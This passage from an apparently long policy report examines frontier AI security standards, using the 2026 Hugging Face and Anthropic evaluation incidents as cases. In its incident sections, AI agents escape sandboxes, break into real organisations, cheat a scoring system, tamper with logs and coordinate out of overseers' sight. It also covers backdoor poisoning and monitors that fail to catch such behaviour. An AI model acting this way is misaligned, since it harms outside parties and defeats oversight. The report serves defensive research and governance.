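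OpenAI had to act on this promise in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and it paused internal work on the model until that work met stricter security controls. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI also paused two weeks of deployment-focused training, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and began rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the old thresholds. Four weeks after the announcement, OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model.

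The threshold led to pauses that must have been expensive, which can be read in OpenAI's favour. But OpenAI was also deciding how much protection it needed to go past the threshold, while it had a product waiting for release. Outsiders would have seen much the same sequence of events whether the new requirement was strict or lax.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied levels of capability to levels of protection, and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not provide the protection in time. Under the 2025 version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had reached a threshold, and the board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge to pause, and Anthropic would now continue if it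 lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The new policy relies on published goals and periodic Risk Reports instead. The security goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is to prevent theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models. Outsiders can usually tell whether a company has paused, but find it much harder to judge whether it has made enough progress towards such a goal.

Risk Reports at least give outsiders something to review. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, examined one part of Anthropic's August report with access to a private version and extensive non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.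 That threshold concerns AI systems that speed up AI research, so it does not directly measure cyber security. The review is still relevant to who should decide whether a threshold has been crossed, because a well-informed outsider was not confident that the models were still below it.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar structure. The February 2025 version lists "critical capability levels" and recommends a security level on RAND's scale for each. It recommends only SL2, the second of the five levels, for its cyber thresholds. The company's own councils approve the response when a model nears a threshold.

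All three companies have made their precautions depend partly on their rivals. OpenAI's framework has a "marginal risk" clause that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In its 2025 text, Google DeepMind warns that its adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar protocols, because some measures do little for society if only one developer takes them. Anthropic's new condition about its lead has the same effect. The weakness Mengesha pointed out in Anthropic's policy therefore applies to all three.

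The law already covers some of this. OpenAI intends its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet baseline requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said when it published the document in May that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation, including internal practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". The company is freer to change those extra practices than the ones the law requires.

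### The attack on Hugging Face

The table lists the main failures that developers or journalists made public in 2026 and that have a reasonably clear timeline.

| Developer | Date | What failed | Who found it | Time to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8–13 July | Agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | 8 days after the attack ended |
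| Anthropic | From April | Models in tests run with Irregular reached the internet and broke into three organisations | Anthropic, in a review that followed OpenAI's disclosure | About 3 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic | January | Another breach in a test built by the same partner | Anthropic, after its first review had missed it | At least 7 months |
| Anthropic | Reportedly from 7 April | Unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through a vendor | Bloomberg reported it | Anthropic confirmed an investigation after the report |

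The Hugging Face attack is the best documented of these. OpenAI was measuring the cyber capability of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol, with some of their safeguards switched off. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that should have kept them off the internet. They escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a supporting service and searched Hugging Face for solutions to the test.

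According to OpenAI's technical report, by 13 July the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, downloaded four private code repositories and reached some internal data. They also had administrator-level control of one group of servers. They altered a private code repository, though the change never reached Hugging Face's products. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

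OpenAI's monitoring had detected problems well before then. On 26 May, agents in a training run got onto the internet, and around the same time an internal team saw an agent using an unsanctioned message board and accessing sites it should not have been able to reach. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to a cyber evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the supporting service crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and closed the routes it had found. It restarted the cyber evaluations two days later, and agents got out by another route the next day.

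This was mostly a failure to act on warnings, though Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes it as a failure to notice them as well. The tools produced alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and people investigated both. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the agents had a message board, or how much the agents' communication mattered. Public disclosure came on 21 July, 56 days after the first observation in May, and for most of that time nobody outside OpenAI could question its reading of the evidence. An outsider might have told OpenAI to stop the tests in June, or might have made the same mistake as the staff on call, who saw an agent misbehaving in an environment built for that purpose.

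Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. It linked the intrusion to itself only on 20 July, when it compared credentials from a separate internal investigation with those Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI went public a day later, which is fast, but by then Hugging Face had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how quickly a developer would disclose a breach that nobody else had noticed.

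OpenAI's response after it understood what had happened supports the case for internal control. On 20 July it stopped the evaluation, removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, and sharply reduced the research environment's access to the internet. By 25 July it had ended all training and use of the research model. Within a month it had a new monitoring system, which Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes as designed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting "concerning activity". In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for each stage, including sandboxes during research, monitoring during internal use and further safeguards after release. These measures concern how fast a developer can act after recognising a problem. The weeks before OpenAI recognised this one mattered more,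 and faster alerts might not have helped then because staff already had alerts.

#### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI also let outside investigators work at its premises for six days on behalf of METR, as described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt was on loan from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigators stated that OpenAI had made no unmarked redactions that mattered to their conclusions.

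The summary of the agents' behaviour is more alarming than the list of damage. Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes shared the message board. Within four hours they found a general way to cheat on the test, and they then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheat. Some of them tried to tamper with logs. An outside auditor would also rely on the developer's logs, so a check that assumes those logs are intact may fail in the cases where it matters.

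OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings in May and June and the decision to carry on testing. The public knows about those because OpenAI chose to describe them, and no independent party has published a check of that description. OpenAI's account may still be accurate, and it includes details that embarrass the company. But outsiders would have learned more about OpenAI's security from an investigation of why the warnings failed than from one of what the agents did afterwards.

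### Anthropic's four breaches

Anthropic's incidents began more simply, because its models did not have to break out of anything. They were attempting capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional network to retrieve secret information. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but they did, because of what Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

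Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software on a public registry for about an hour, during which 15 real systems ran it. The model then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model compromised a third organisation's application, but stopped when it concluded the target was real. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

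Anthropic hadn't noticed either. It started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had found all three incidents by the next day. It stopped all cyber evaluations on the first day of the review, notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and published on 30 July. The delay in the earliest case was about three months, almost all of it before Anthropic started looking.

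Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Six of the 141,006 runs in the July review led to a breach, or about one in 23,500. A random 1% sample of those runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample would have had about a 47% chance.

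While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its full review had missed. The set contained a fourth breach, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then ran a first-stage scan over roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, and found no other case of similar severity. An outside investigator could not easily have organised a search on that scale, but Anthropic found the missing transcripts because it was preparing evidence for METR.

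Anthropic also revised its explanation in a later assessment. In July, it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now attributes them partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify its actions. When researchers re-ran the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at its target, which it had not mentioned in its July account.

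To its credit, Anthropic published a correction that made its models look worse. But for some weeks, the only detailed explanation outsiders had was one that the company later partly withdrew. Greg Casar (2026), a US congressman, complained in early September that Anthropic had refused to release its logs, so nobody outside could evaluate its claim that production safeguards would have prevented the incidents. He also asked whether Anthropic could affirm that the three breaches were the only ones, and it turned out that it could not. Anthropic later reported that the cyber filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents. A separate monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

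Anthropic held back most of the transcripts to protect the organisations that its models had attacked, which is a reasonable concern. It did release the Mythos 5 transcript, and it signed an agreement giving METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Giving a trusted investigator access can answer much of Casar's complaint without publicly exposing victims' weaknesses.

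#### Access to Mythos Preview

The Mythos Preview case is a different kind of incident, and there is less public evidence for it. VPN Central's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic's restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*, which relays a Bloomberg report, dates the access to 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic had restricted the model because of its cyber capability, and confirmed that it was investigating.

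Using a model through a vendor's account is less serious than copying its weights, because the developer can cut off access. But Anthropic's commercial interest, reputation and public warnings all gave it strong reasons to protect this model, and a small group still reportedly gained access on the first day through the systems of a company working for Anthropic. If the report is right, the developer's strong incentive did not carry over to that company.

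### What the incidents have in common

None of the failures in the table involved stolen weights, which fits the expectation that developers best protect what they themselves would lose. Anthropic's April effort also fits, since it tightened access to weights and customer data but, as the company later wrote, missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". In those evaluations, the harm from a failure fell on people outside the company.

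A more innocent possibility is that both companies were slow to apply what they knew. Everything inside a capture-the-flag exercise is fictional, so the exercise looked harmless until models became good enough to do real damage when something went wrong. Yet the danger was imaginable, because OpenAI had already warned in its framework in 2025 that a model able to bypass sandboxes could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. The published record isn't enough to tell whether the cause was weak incentives or an ordinary blind spot. Liability or fines would correct weak incentives, whereas a blind spot calls for outside review or news of another company's accident.

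Misuse safeguards vary as well: a comparison that the research group FAR.AI published in August 2026 found that AI services resist misuse very unevenly.

OpenAI's publication of news of an accident in July gave Anthropic a reason to search its own records, and within three days Anthropic had found breaches going back to April. OpenAI had part of this information in late May, when its team saw agents reaching the internet. Had OpenAI shared it then, Anthropic might have searched two months earlier. That would have been too late to prevent the breaches in January and April, but perhaps in time to prevent the one that Casar's letter dates to June.

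Anthropic might not have acted on the May observation even if OpenAI had shared it. OpenAI's own staff did not treat it as urgent, and Anthropic's staff might have filed away a secondhand note about it. In July, Anthropic was reacting to a break-in at a well-known company. No developer worked under a shared standard during the same months, so nobody can compare the two arrangements. The technical causes also differed. A rule to confirm before each test that the environment is sealed would probably have prevented Anthropic's breaches, since Anthropic believes they would not have occurred in an isolated environment. That rule would not have revealed the unknown flaw that OpenAI's agents used. In OpenAI's case, a rule to stop testing after a serious loss of control, and to resume only after an independent review of the cause, seems more likely to have helped.

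Counting incidents is an even worse guide to which company is safest. Anthropic has four known breaches partly because it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published what it found. A developer with no known breaches may have better containment, or may not have looked. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly argues in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern, though they do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical. Commercial pressure cannot be the whole explanation for these incidents, because AISI, which has no model to sell, also had one after deliberately giving a model internet access.

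Irregular, an outside partner, built the environments involved in all four of Anthropic's breaches. Meta and Google also had cases in tests run with Irregular, and OpenAI used it to assess Astra. A specialist that serves several developers can protect all of them with a fix it makes after one client's accident, but it can also repeat a mistake for each of them. Anthropic and Irregular each had a chance to check the connection, and neither was aware of the error until late July. In such arrangements, each party can easily assume that the other has checked.

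A shared standard could assign that duty to one of them in writing. Anthropic has started to do this by contract. It asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, including checking the sandbox before each evaluation. But the risk of a common flaw would grow if a standard led developers to send their tests to a few approved firms. Irregular's clients had a version of this problem even without a shared standard.

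## What a shared security standard would require

By late 2026, several organisations had drafted parts of a possible standard. Much of this work concerns theft of model weights and builds on a RAND report on the subject. The drafts contain much less on keeping a model inside its test environment, although that was where the worst failures of 2026 occurred.

### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) examines how attackers might steal a frontier model's weights and what would stop them. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to reach and copy the weights. They included a vector if they found a successful real-world use, if several experts knew of non-public cases, or if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge.

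They also sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources and asked the experts how feasible each vector was for each class. Each security level matches one class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level institutions |
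| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

With levels defined this way, a minister can ask for protection against criminal gangs without knowing how to configure a network. But a level is also a forecast about attacks that mostly haven't happened. RAND's feasibility scores are rough averages, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors. The experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

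RAND left out tampering with a model and misuse through ordinary accounts. It focused on weights because a thief who has them needs little more than computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) of output.

### Where developers stand

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in 2025, brings together security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. According to its publication *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practices at frontier developers do not reach SL5, and they probably won't before AI can automate much of AI research.

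The Task Force exists to promote SL5, so it has a reason to stress the gap. But the people it thanks in its draft standard include the security chief of OpenAI and a deputy security chief of Anthropic, who would have little to gain from exaggerating their employers' weaknesses. The Task Force also isn't a fully independent check on RAND, since at least three of the people it thanks advised on the 2024 report.

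The best available judgement on the lower levels comes from a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which says the measures at these levels match practices that most frontier developers "might already be implementing". Nobody appears to have published an independent rating of individual developers. Outsiders can be fairly confident that developers fall short of SL5, but they can't tell whether a particular company is at SL2 or SL4.

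### The draft SL5 standard

The most detailed draft is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which the Task Force released as version 0.1 in March. It is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many entries contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. An overlay fills some of these blanks and adds guidance for a particular purpose. This one covers 43 controls in ten families, from access control to supply chains.

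One control is close to the rule that two people must approve any transfer of weights. NIST's text requires dual authorisation for whichever actions the organisation chooses. Under the overlay, developers should concentrate on operations that involve protected models or their encryption keys. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must hold the highest of five staff clearance levels. Developers should enforce the rule technically, for example by splitting a key so that neither person can act alone. But each developer still chooses the exact list of actions, so two companies could apply the same control quite differently.

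The draft places protected models on a network with no outside connections. Systems that need direct access to weights sit in "weight enclaves", smaller isolated areas of that network where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run. Experiments carried out by AI models run elsewhere on the network, in confined environments with limited privileges.

A developer that met all 43 controls in the draft would still not have reached SL5, because the draft covers only measures that need long preparation. Later versions will add most of the controls from existing high-security government baselines.

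#### One control, from threat to evidence

An intruder who gets into a weight enclave unnoticed still has to send a very large file out. The overlay's version of control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", therefore requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave the enclave, and this limit holds even if every alarm fails.

The time needed to copy a model is its size divided by the permitted transfer rate. A hypothetical 2-terabyte model, for example, is 16 trillion bits.

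| Outbound limit | Time to copy the model |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |
| 0.1 megabits per second | about 5 years |

A limit of one megabit per second still lets through roughly 20,000 English words a second, which is plenty for a research team reading results. An intruder who could compress the weights to a quarter of their size could copy them out in 46 days instead of 185, so the limit has to be based on the size of the smallest copy worth stealing.

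The method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, so it would fail for a popular product. Sending 100,000 customers 50 words a second each would take about 240 megabits per second, enough to send out the whole model in under 19 hours. The draft avoids this by prohibiting all outside connections. Its main use case is a company close to fully automated AI research, where much of a model's value comes from internal use.

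The draft rules would prevent a developer from selling access to a model running on an SL5 network. They could still protect that model before release, when a theft would give attackers their longest head start. After release, the copies that serve customers would need different rules.

A developer could show that it meets the control by producing the specifications of the limiting device, a map of every outbound connection, and the result of an attempt to exceed the limit. It would also need records of the encrypted drives used for larger transfers, because a thief might steal a drive instead. NIST's text already requires regular exfiltration tests, in which testers try to get data out.

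Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set the limit or the test frequency. Developers must make theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", but each can decide what is acceptable. The control can become a common requirement only when the standard includes a number. It could, for example, require that copying a protected model through the boundary take at least a year. For the 2-terabyte model, this means a limit of about 0.5 megabits per second.

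#### What takes years to prepare

The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Much of the preparation has to start well before that decision.

The draft borrows from US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, which require unbroken walls, floors and ceilings and shielding against electromagnetic emissions. Equipment racks in the enclaves need shielding that cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. Developers would find this shielding hard to add to a finished data centre.

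AI chips take even longer to change, because manufacturers have to include security features before they finalise a chip's design. The draft requires chips that can keep their memory private from the host computer, block unsigned code, and prove their configuration to an outsider (attestation). Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host computer's processor for some of this protection, and commercial security designs generally don't cover physical attacks.

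Staff vetting depends partly on governments. The draft copies the disclosure form for US security clearances, but a private employer can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully use. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether these checks are enough against a foreign intelligence service.

The company's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify that its buildings comply. The draft lists as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance. Self-certification is a serious weakness in a standard that outsiders are supposed to be able to check, and stronger physical security would not fix it.

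### What the other drafts add

Limits on outgoing data can't protect an idea that someone can explain in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply RAND's method to algorithmic insights, the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival who learned these techniques could build a dangerous model sooner without stealing any weights.

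The report identifies 44 attack vectors, and the experts consulted rated human ones, such as careless conversation, as highly feasible even for weak attackers. Its main remedy is compartmentalisation, so that fewer people know the whole of a technique. A developer may reasonably choose a high security level for its weights and a lower one for its insights, because insights are much more disruptive to protect.

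*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, concludes that widely used security standards remain useful but were not designed for the data centres that train frontier models. They are based on the assumption that most of the important traffic crosses the edge of the network, where a firewall can inspect it. During training, however, huge volumes of data move between chips inside the network, often with nothing in place to inspect them.

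FAI also says that existing standards don't protect checkpoints well enough. These are portable copies of the model that developers save during training so that they can recover from a crash. A rule that covered only the finished weights would leave many unfinished versions open to theft.

NIST is writing its own overlays, and its related Cyber AI Profile adapts the agency's general cybersecurity guidance to AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, which NIST renamed in October 2026, lists an overlay for AI developers among five planned uses. The outline NIST published in January was for a different use, predictive AI. NIST says organisations may use "as many – or as few" of the overlays' suggestions as they like, so the overlays would give developers a common vocabulary without committing them to common requirements.

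The drafts also start from different baselines. The January outline, NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026), assumes that an organisation already has NIST's controls for moderate-impact systems. FAI recommends starting from the high-impact set, and the SL5 draft will build on a military baseline. Two developers could therefore both claim to follow an AI overlay on SP 800-53 yet have very different security.

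None of these documents settles which models need protection. The Frontier Model Forum has found some agreement among its members, whose cyber thresholds typically depend on whether a model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or can complete an attack by itself. The Forum suggests using the computing power used in training as a first filter, then comparing the model's abilities with those of a reference model. That would be easier to standardise than each company's own wording. But members don't agree on what counts as "state of the art" security, so thresholds based on whether a model can defeat it are still hard to compare.

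The broadest proposal is OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy blueprint dated 21 October 2026. It calls on governments to require frontier developers, companies that host models, companies that build products on them, and users to secure the systems they control. Hosts matter because they also run open-weight models, which rules about developers' storage cannot cover, although anyone with suitable hardware can run those models without a host. OpenAI cites its own agents' attack on Hugging Face as a reason for stronger standards across the industry. It has a commercial interest in rules that bind its rivals and customers, but the legal duties it proposes would bind OpenAI too.

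### What the drafts leave out

An attacker may want to change a model instead of stealing it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. The paper cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to plant a backdoor in models of several sizes. A subverted coding model could insert security flaws into the software of thousands of companies. No counterpart to RAND's levels exists for this threat. The SL5 draft does require developers to isolate and screen outside data, but according to the draft, nobody can yet reliably detect malicious content planted by a skilled attacker.

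Containment is a more urgent omission, given what happened in 2026. Version 0.1 of the SL5 draft treats a misbehaving model as a kind of insider threat but has no measures specifically for it. The isolated network would help, but only partly. If OpenAI had run its July tests on a network without outside connections, its agents could not have reached Hugging Face, but they could still have taken over other systems inside OpenAI, as they did.

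The draft would also have done little about tests run elsewhere, such as those in the environments Irregular built for Anthropic. Some useful tests need a connection, so a ban would not be a complete answer.

A chapter on containment could start from the known failures. The requirements suggested below follow from those incidents and do not come from any of the drafts.

| What went wrong | Possible requirement | Evidence |
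|---|---|---|
| A supposedly sealed test had internet access | Try to connect to the outside before every run, and start only if the attempt fails | Logged result for each run |
| A fictional target had a real company's name | Use names and addresses that no real organisation can own | Test configuration |
| Agents escaped through a supporting service | Treat every service they can reach as part of the boundary, and attack it before the test | List of services and test results |
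| Staff resumed tests soon after a loss of control | Resume only after someone outside the team has reviewed the cause | Signed and dated review |

These rules are cheap compared with a shielded building, and developers could adopt most of them within weeks.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) describes what OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. AI systems now sort almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts, and models search its network for paths an attacker could take. Such a search might find a weak supporting service before an agent does.

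### Fixed checklists and changing models

A common objection is that a written standard will be out of date before developers have finished complying with it. This is more likely for the parts that cover software, tests of AI behaviour and capability thresholds than for physical protections. Walls and radio shielding don't need an update whenever a new model comes out, and the SL5 draft relies on an emissions standard from 1992.

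One reply is to state the required outcome and let developers choose the method. The rule about copying a model in less than a year would still apply if hardware changed, and it would scale with the size of the model. Letting developers choose the method also reduces the risk that they all buy the same flawed product. But an outcome is useful in a standard only if it comes with a number or a test. OpenAI's promise of safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk is also an outcome requirement, and outsiders can't tell whether the company has met it.

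The standard could test containment by having a model try to escape. Testers would put the strongest available model in the environment, with its safeguards off, and tell it to reach a marked server outside. They would need to run the test inside a second sealed network in case the model succeeded. The test would get harder as models improved, without anyone rewriting the rule. Passing would be limited evidence of containment, because the next model, or the same one on its hundredth attempt, might escape.

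A standard could also have tiers, with stricter requirements for more capable models. This keeps costs down for developers whose models pose little danger, but it works only for measures that a developer can introduce quickly. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which would mean roughly a 200-fold increase in three years. A company that began to design a secure building when its model crossed a threshold would finish far too late. The standard would have to require developers to start slow measures like this early, based on a forecast that might be wrong.

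Scheduled revision is easier. The blanks in SP 800-53 let a standards body change a number without rewriting the control around it. OpenAI favours this approach in its blueprint, which proposes agreeing on safeguards now and strengthening them as capabilities grow. A revision can also weaken a rule, as when Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. Under a shared standard, a company that wanted a weaker rule would at least have to persuade others.

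### The cost to research

Strict security slows research, including research that makes models safer. Under the SL5 draft, researchers must study a model's internal workings inside a weight enclave. The draft bans interactive coding there and requires all code to be tested and signed before it runs. Researchers often change a few lines, look at the result and change them again. If each approval took a day, someone who now tries 20 variations in a day would need almost a month.

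Access would also be more difficult. Only people with the highest clearance could enter the secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present. Outside investigators such as METR's would probably need an escort throughout. These rules are meant to stop spies, but they could also make it harder for investigators to check the company's claims.

Much safety research needs only a model's outputs or can use a less capable model. The draft lets researchers work more freely outside the enclaves and applies only to models the developer has designated for protection. This helps less with research into dangerous behaviour that appears only in the most capable models. Strict rules would also slow the work that makes models more capable, but safety research wouldn't necessarily benefit, because rivals under looser rules may not slow down.

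The burden depends heavily on the security level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the first two levels for protecting insights add little burden, and that the third is probably still workable in an ordinary company. Levels four and five could restrict researchers' travel and communication. It makes sense to require the lower levels soon and to reserve the highest for models whose theft would do exceptional damage. For those models, developers and governments could agree in advance how outside researchers would get access.

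Safeguards against misuse can also hinder defenders. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, writes that Hugging Face first tried commercial AI services when it investigated the July attack. The services' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator handling attack code from an attacker. Ondrejka's company sells AI software to the military and would benefit from easier access, as he acknowledges. But the problem is real, and a standard that requires strong safeguards should also require a quick way for verified defenders to get past them.

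### Whether established practice is enough

Meserole argued that frontier AI security mostly requires established practices, and the drafts partly support this. Three of them build on the same NIST catalogue, and FAI calls many of its controls foundational. The attack on Hugging Face also involved a familiar mistake. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's agents combined credentials that had leaked online with previously unknown flaws.

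In November 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, a security company, would help attack its systems to find weaknesses. This is ordinary penetration testing with stronger tools, and it may well reveal problems that a written standard would miss. But OpenAI chose the testers, and no common rule requires it to publish or fix what they find.

Established practice gives less coverage to problems that are new with AI, which include protecting model checkpoints and traffic between chips, detecting poisoned training data, and containing agents that try to leave a test. A shared standard could therefore be fairly short, using an existing baseline for most things and adding new text for these gaps. Meserole's point is a good reason not to write hundreds of new controls, but a weaker reason to let each developer apply the old ones by itself, because Anthropic and Irregular both failed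 to check an internet connection even though they knew how.

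## How outsiders can check compliance

A shared standard could require developers to confirm before every run that the test environment is sealed, but this requirement would achieve little if outsiders couldn't tell whether developers had followed it.

A developer's claim that it checks for internet access before each run is verifiable only if some evidence would look different if the claim were false. If the developer skipped the check, the logs for those runs would show no attempt to reach the internet. Because the developer could forge log entries, an outsider who wanted more certainty could deliberately open a connection and see whether the run still started.

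### What each kind of evidence can show

Document review is the cheapest method. The checker reads policies, risk assessments, network diagrams and records of decisions, and can learn whether a rule exists and which systems it covers. But a document records only what somebody intended or believed. In Anthropic's breaches, the prompts stated that the models had no internet access, and a reviewer who relied on them would have approved the tests.

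Interviews can reveal where practice differs from the rules. An engineer may mention, for example, an emergency account that everyone uses when the approval system is slow. But the checker learns only what staff know and are willing to say. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them attributed their dismissal to how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, interviews at OpenAI will be less informative, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

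Configuration evidence, such as firewall settings, lists of who can open which files, and logs, comes from the running systems. It can show how one system was set up at one moment. The checker still has to confirm that the settings come from the system in use and that no other system has different ones.

In adversarial testing, the checkers have permission to attack the developer's systems, often starting from an ordinary employee's account. One successful attack can disprove a security claim. For example, if a tester gets a marked file out with a single approval, the two-person rule doesn't work. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that a claim is true, because the result also depends on the testers' skill and time. OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw that a human team with a week to look might well have missed.

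Continuous monitoring automatically sends the checker logs and settings, which can show that a control stayed on between visits. It covers only the routes that someone thought to watch. People also still have to interpret the alerts, and OpenAI's staff misjudged alerts in June.

#### How attestation works

Attestation replaces some of the trust in people with cryptography. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key inside a chip. When the machine starts, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the software it loads, and any change to the software changes the fingerprint. The checker sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the fingerprint. The signature shows that the reply came from a genuine chip, and the random number shows that it isn't a recording of an old reply. The checker then compares the fingerprint with that of software it has already examined.

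A matching attestation shows which software the machine loaded. It doesn't rule out flaws in that software, and it doesn't cover other machines. A developer could honestly attest a thousand servers and keep an unprotected copy of the weights on another.

Attestation also relies on the chip's maker being trustworthy and on nobody having extracted the chip's key. Current AI chips don't protect the key well, particularly against physical attacks. For now, attestation can support other evidence about a developer's security but can't replace it.

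### Audits and assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for combining these methods. Its more than 40 contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do outside assessments and could gain work if developers adopted the plan.

One definition of frontier AI auditing covers two kinds of rigorous third-party work: verifying developers' safety and security claims, and evaluating their systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require "deep, secure access to non-public information". An auditor who only verifies claims can truthfully pass a developer that promises very little. A shared standard would let auditors measure the developer against something other than its own promises.

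Brundage and colleagues concluded that auditing in this sense did not yet exist in December 2025, although they counted a METR review of Anthropic among the first examples of their lowest level. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. They mainly tested what models could do and paid much less attention to how companies managed risk. Their assessments were one-off, and developers sometimes published results without naming the evaluator or describing the method.

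The plan calls for auditors to consider the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. A developer may protect its public service well and leave its research servers exposed. It may also have customers who run a customised model in their own data centres, where the developer's usual controls don't apply.

Four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) express how much confidence an audit can justify. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

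| Level | Length and cost | What auditors receive | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Query access to several versions of a model, written statements, interviews with key staff | Most of what the company tells them |
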